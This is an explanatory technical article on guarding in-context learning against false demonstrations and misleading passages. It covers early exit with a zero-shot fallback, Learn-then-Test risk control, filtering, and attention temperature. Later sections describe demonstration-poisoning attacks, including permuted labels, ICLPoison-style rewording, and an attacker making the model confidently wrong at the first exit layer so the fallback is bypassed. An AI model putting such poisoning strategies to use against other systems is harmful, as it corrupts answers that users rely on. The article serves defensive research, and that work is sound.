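Early exit means taking a model's answer from a middle layer instead of the last one. Researchers developed it to save computation, since a model often reaches its answer to an easy input well before the last layer. Wynn and colleagues use it against overthinking, with an exit layer that varies by input. Halawi and colleagues had switched off the same late layers or heads for every input.

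The model first reads the prompt with the demonstrations in it. At each layer where an exit is allowed, the system decodes the hidden state into probabilities for the task's labels, much as the logit lens does. The highest of these probabilities is the model's confidence at that layer. The system then follows a simple procedure:

1. At the first permitted layer, compare the confidence with a threshold, $\lambda$.
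2. If the confidence is at least $\lambda$, give that layer's preferred label and stop.
3. If not, run the next layer and compare again.
4. If even the last layer falls short, discard the demonstrations and give the model's zero-shot answer.

Suppose a 32-layer model processes a favourable review with the threshold set at 80%. For simplicity, the system can exit only at layers 16, 24 and 32.

| Demonstrations (invented figures) | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | System's answer |
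|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive, 70% | Positive, 88% | not run | Positive |
| False, set A | Positive, 82% | not run | not run | Positive |
| False, set B | Positive, 60% | Negative, 55% | Negative, 72% | the zero-shot answer |
| False, set C | Negative, 84% | not run | not run | Negative |

With set A, the system stops before the false labels can change the answer. With set B, the model is never confident enough to stop early, so the system starts again without the demonstrations. Two-step inference, by contrast, keeps the reasoning written with them. The system fails on set C because the model is confident and wrong at the first exit. Confidence measures only how strongly a model prefers one label, and false demonstrations can raise it.

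On a two-label task, the higher of the two probabilities can't be below 50%, so any threshold up to 50% makes the system stop at the first permitted layer. A threshold close to 100% makes the system use the zero-shot answer for nearly every question, which is safe relative to the zero-shot baseline but loses any gains from good demonstrations.

Wynn and colleagues allow exits only from the second half of the network, so layer 16 at the earliest in their 32-layer models. In the early layers, the models were often confident in wrong answers, so no threshold allowed exits there without losing accuracy. But layer 16 is rather late for stopping false demonstrations. In Llama-2-7B, one of the models they tested, Halawi and colleagues had found that the effects of correct and false prompts begin to diverge between layers 13 and 17.

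The system also needs contextual calibration, which corrects for label bias. Without it, accuracy and confidence were unstable from layer to layer. The choice of confidence measure matters less. On a hate-speech task, Wynn and colleagues also tried the gap between the two highest probabilities and a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The same threshold gave a different amount of harm depending on the measure, but their method for choosing the threshold worked with all three.

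### Counting the harm from context

To choose a threshold, the operator needs a measure of harm. Wynn and colleagues compare the system's answer with the zero-shot answer of the same model to the same question:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error with context} - \text{zero-shot error}$$

Each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The loss is therefore +1 when the context changes a right zero-shot answer to a wrong one, −1 when it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and 0 when the answers with and without context are both right or both wrong. Falling back to the zero-shot answer always gives a loss of 0.

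The risk, or average loss, is the share of answers that context changes from right to wrong minus the share it changes from wrong to right. This equals zero-shot accuracy minus accuracy with context, which is the negative of the zero-shot gap.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on early exit, used a different comparison. It introduced CALM, which generates text faster by letting easy tokens exit early. On news summaries, one version used an average of 1.7 of a T5 model's 8 decoder layers per token, with an estimated speed-up of 3.5 times.

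CALM compares the early-exit output with the full model's output for the same prompt. It can measure how much the two texts differ, which doesn't require correct answers. It can also use correct answers to measure how much the error increases relative to the full model.

Neither form of CALM would detect harmful demonstrations. Suppose false demonstrations lead both layer 16 and the last layer to label a positive review negative, though the model labels it correctly zero-shot. CALM's loss is 0 because the two layers agree. Wynn and colleagues' loss is +1 because the model was right zero-shot and is now wrong.

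If layer 16 instead gives the right answer and only the last layer is wrong, CALM's text comparison penalises the early exit for disagreeing with the full model. CALM's error comparison records 0 because it does not count improvements.

### Learn-then-Test

If the operator tries many thresholds on a calibration set and keeps any whose average loss looks acceptable, an unsafe threshold can pass by chance. This becomes more likely as the operator tries more thresholds. If 20 thresholds are all unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

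Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a general method that allows for this. They developed it for tasks such as finding objects in photographs, but it applies to any model with an adjustable setting. If it returns a threshold $\hat\lambda$, that threshold comes with the following guarantee:

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $R$ is the risk, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the failure probability. (Schuster and colleagues swap $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.) With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, context adds at most 5 errors per 100 questions on average, unless the calibration set is misleading, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

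This 5% applies to the draw of the calibration set, not to individual questions. An operator who draws an unlucky set could deploy a threshold that leaves the risk above the tolerance for as long as the system runs.

For each candidate threshold, the method first assumes that the threshold is unsafe, meaning its true risk exceeds $\varepsilon$. It then calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of results at least this good if that were true. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

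The method then corrects for the number of thresholds, most simply with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability $\delta$ by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, each threshold needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

Fixed sequence testing is often less demanding. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

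The operator can use any threshold that passes, such as the one that saves the most computation. If none passes, Angelopoulos and colleagues' method returns no threshold, and an operator of Wynn and colleagues' system can always give the zero-shot answer.

Simpler methods of risk control require the risk to move in one direction as the threshold rises. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk in their system often did not. One likely reason is that a low threshold lets the system exit before the false labels dominate its prediction, a moderate one keeps it running into the late layers, where those labels do the most damage, and a high one makes it return the zero-shot answer. Learn-then-Test works however the risk changes with the threshold.

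### Keeping the negative losses

Wynn and colleagues use p-values that require losses between 0 and 1, but their loss can be −1. Schuster and colleagues had solved the same problem by clipping, which sets every negative loss to 0. After clipping, context that repairs answers has the same loss as context that does nothing.

Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the tolerance:

$$\text{loss}' = \frac{\text{loss} + 1}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon + 1}{2}$$

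A loss of −1 becomes 0, a loss of 0 becomes 0.5, and a loss of +1 stays at 1. The same transformation applies to the tolerance, so the rescaled risk is within the rescaled tolerance exactly when the original risk is within the original tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and, at some threshold, context changes 10% of the answers in the calibration set from right to wrong, corrects 20% and leaves 70% unchanged.

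| Effect of context (invented figures) | Share of cases | Original loss | Clipped loss | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils the answer | 10% | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs the answer | 20% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Tolerance | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Context helps on balance here, so the original average is well within the tolerance. After clipping, the average is twice the tolerance, so the threshold fails, and collecting more cases with the same proportions would not change that. After rescaling, the average of 0.45 is below the limit of 0.525, but the operator still has to show that this result is not due to chance.

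Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value from the number of cases, $n$, and the distance between the average and the tolerance:

$$p = e^{-2n(0.525 - 0.45)^2}$$

With 100 cases, $p$ is about 0.32, too high to certify the threshold. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.00001. A single test at the 5% level would need 267 cases, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds would raise that to 533. Researchers use a tighter bound called Hoeffding-Bentkus, but with 100 cases $p$ is still about 0.22. An operator with few labelled examples may therefore have to give up demonstrations that help.

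Rescaling helps most when context corrects many answers, but it can make certification harder than clipping does when context rarely changes anything. For example, if the threshold is so high that the system always falls back, every loss is 0. The rescaled average is then 0.5, only 0.025 below the tolerance, and Hoeffding's bound would need about 2,400 cases to certify the threshold at the 5% level. After clipping, 600 would be enough.

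This matters for the order in which an operator tests thresholds. Always falling back needs no test because it gives the zero-shot answer by construction, but thresholds just below that point have nearly the same problem. With 1,000 cases, an operator who started from the strictest threshold and stopped at the first failure might stop immediately and never reach a looser threshold, like the one in the table, that would pass easily. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any order the operator chooses without looking at the calibration data, and suggest that separate data can help find a good one.

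### Results on classification tasks

Wynn and colleagues tested the system on eight classification tasks, including film reviews, financial news, hate speech and question types. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each, trained further to make its middle layers more useful. They calibrated the system on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. Half of the prompts had correct demonstrations and half had permuted labels.

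The measured risk, averaged over 100 repetitions, stayed within the tolerance for every model, task and tolerance level. This also held when 5%, 10%, 25% or 90% of demonstrations were false, provided the calibration data had the same share of false demonstrations as the test data.

These results agree with the theory but don't test it very strictly. The guarantee concerns how often a calibration set leads to a bad threshold, so the most direct check would count the repetitions that exceeded the tolerance. An average over 100 repetitions can be within the tolerance even if some of them exceeded it. The paper also gives no value for the failure probability.

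At a tolerance of 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers with rescaling than with clipping, on average over all tasks and models. This figure compares two versions of the same system, not the system with an ordinary model. Clipping also made the system fall back to zero-shot much more often. Each fallback takes a lot of compute, because the model runs every layer with the demonstrations and then runs again without them.

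The accuracy results were mixed. On most tasks, some thresholds kept at least 95% of the gain from correct demonstrations and still did better than the full model when the demonstrations were false. But false demonstrations can badly mislead the full model, so a system that does better than it could still be below zero-shot on those prompts. On other tasks, Wynn and colleagues found that thresholds that protected more against false demonstrations also lost more of the benefit of correct ones.

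All the false demonstrations in these tests had permuted labels, and no prompt mixed correct and false demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues leave mixed prompts to future work. Such prompts may be more common in practice, since a careless user is more likely to mislabel one example than all of them.

### Misleading passages

Wynn and colleagues also tried the system with T5-Large on SQuAD 2.0, the dataset they used for their test of misleading passages, which look relevant but don't contain the answer. T5-Large writes its answer as text, so the system needs a rule for combining the model's confidence in several tokens.

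The rule they chose falls back only if every token in the answer misses the threshold. They also tried two stricter rules, but one always fell back at any threshold above zero, and the other fell back about 80% of the time or more.

With the chosen rule, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer on 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the answerable ones. The zero-shot answer was better in 71% of the fallbacks on misleading passages, so falling back improved the answer on about 2% of those questions. The zero-shot answer would have been better on about 20% of them, so low confidence identified only around a tenth of the cases in which ignoring the passage would have helped.

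These figures are only a rough guide, but they show how the system can miss harmful context when the model reads a misleading passage and is confident in its answer.

### Early exit in newer models

The four Llama models are based on releases from 2023 and 2024. Early exit may save less computation in newer models, according to *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026). Wei, Du and colleagues measured how many layers a model could skip while losing at most 5% of accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used an oracle, an idealised exit rule that is given in advance how closely each layer's output matches the last layer's.

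| Model | Full accuracy | Accuracy with early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% |

The saving is about one and a half of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Llama-3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, is an exception to the trend. Wei, Du and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be better suited to early exit and that instruction tuning makes a model less suited to it.

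This is only indirect evidence about protection from false demonstrations. The oracle identifies layers that agree with the last one, while a safeguard needs a layer that is right when the last one is wrong. The study also compared the layers' scores for the whole vocabulary, whereas Wynn and colleagues compare a few label words, which is easier to do from a middle layer.

If newer models form their answers only in the last few layers, there may be no useful answer to take before the false labels have an effect. The system would then have to rely mainly on its zero-shot fallback. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't depend on early exit. An operator who can see only a model's final probabilities could use a version without early exits, which answers zero-shot whenever the last layer's confidence is too low.

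### Good context can hide bad context

The guarantee limits an average over all contexts, so gains from good demonstrations can offset harm from bad ones. Suppose the chosen threshold has the following effects:

| Demonstrations (invented figures) | Answers spoiled | Answers repaired | Average loss | Average clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 22% | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| False | 28% | 3% | +0.25 | 0.28 |

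If 500 questions come with correct demonstrations and 500 with false ones, the system makes 100 fewer errors than zero-shot on the first 500 and 125 more on the second. The net effect is 25 extra errors in 1,000, or a risk of 0.025, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. But for a user whose demonstrations are false, the error rate is 25 percentage points higher than zero-shot, five times the tolerance.

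Clipping would reject this threshold, because the average clipped loss is 0.15. It wouldn't do so if false demonstrations were rarer. If they made up 10% of the prompts, the average clipped loss would be:

$$0.1 \times 0.28 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.046$$

The threshold now passes, but it harms users with false demonstrations just as much as before. Wynn and colleagues state that clipping gives no guarantee for prompts with false demonstrations taken alone, and in some of their experiments the risk on those prompts exceeded the tolerance.

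Clipping does give a weaker limit. If a share $q$ of the prompts has false demonstrations and the average clipped loss over all prompts is at most $\varepsilon$, the average loss on the prompts with false demonstrations can't exceed $\varepsilon/q$. With a tolerance of 0.05, this limit is 0.10 if half the prompts have false demonstrations and 0.50 if a tenth do. Rescaling gives no such limit, because large enough gains on other prompts can offset almost any harm.

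Wynn and colleagues would like to control the risk separately for correct and false demonstrations, but point out that the system can't know in advance which kind it has received. The system therefore can't use a different threshold for each kind, but the operator can still choose one threshold that is safe for both, because the operator knows which demonstrations in the calibration set are false.

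Learn-then-Test can control several risks at once, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, so the operator could require a threshold to pass separate tests on the correct and false prompts. The threshold in the example above would fail on the false prompts. But a threshold strict enough to pass both tests might discard most of the benefit of good demonstrations, and each group would need enough calibration cases of its own.

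Testing each type of demonstration separately would still average over other differences between cases. A hospital's system could pass both tests and yet perform much worse than zero-shot for children if they make up only a small share of its patients.

### When use differs from calibration

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A change in the share of prompts with false demonstrations breaks this assumption. With the losses in the table, the risk is 0.025 when that share is 50%, exceeds the tolerance above about 56%, and reaches 0.16 at 80%.

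An attacker can also use a kind of false demonstration missing from the calibration set. A threshold that passed with permuted labels has no guarantee against reworded examples with correct labels, as in ICLPoison, or against prompts whose examples all have the same label. If the attacker knows how the system works, the best strategy is to make the model confidently wrong at the first permitted layer, so that the system never reaches the zero-shot fallback.

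Adding known attacks to the calibration set would help against those attacks, at least when they occur in the proportions the operator chose, but not against new ones. Only a setting that always ignores demonstrations would protect against every harmful demonstration.

Changes made without malice can have the same effect, such as when a clinic starts to treat different patients, or a developer updates the model or rewords the instruction. The operator would then need new labelled cases and a new test. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strong guarantee for particular groups or for the worst prompts, and that it could create a false sense of security if nobody monitors the system.

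### Filtering and attention temperature

An operator could instead try to filter out bad demonstrations before they reach the model. This would keep the good examples in a mixed prompt, whereas the zero-shot fallback discards every demonstration. But the filter needs a way to identify the bad ones.

A simple filter would drop any example whose label differs from the model's zero-shot answer. If the model answers 80% of the examples correctly zero-shot, this filter would remove a fifth of the correctly labeled ones, and the model has the most to learn from the examples it gets wrong. Like He and colleagues' filter for improbable text, it would also keep many examples that an attacker had reworded without changing the label.

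Attention temperature changes how a model weighs its demonstrations. An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores first:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}(\text{scores}/\tau)$$

If two examples have scores of 2 and 0, they get weights of 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature therefore spreads attention more evenly, so the highest-scoring example counts for less.

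Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, work out the best temperature for a simplified transformer that learns linear functions from its prompt. The expected squared error has the form:

$$\text{error}(\tau) = \frac{a}{\tau^2} - \frac{b}{\tau} + c$$

When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the error is lowest at temperature $\tau = 2a/b$. Random noise in the demonstrations' labels increases $a$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, so the best temperature is higher when labels are noisier. The noise term in $a$ is divided by the length of the prompt, so it matters less when there are many examples. Demir and Doğan also report that adjusting the temperature improved question answering by GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B when the demonstrations were noisy.

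Spreading attention more evenly makes sense for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it is unlikely to help with permuted labels, since an average of reversed labels is still reversed. To use the formula, an operator would also have to estimate the distribution of inputs, tasks and noise in deployment.

Neither filtering nor changing the temperature guarantees that performance stays close to zero-shot. But an operator could use Learn-then-Test to choose the strictness of a filter or the temperature of an attention head, with the same loss and the same limits as for an exit threshold.
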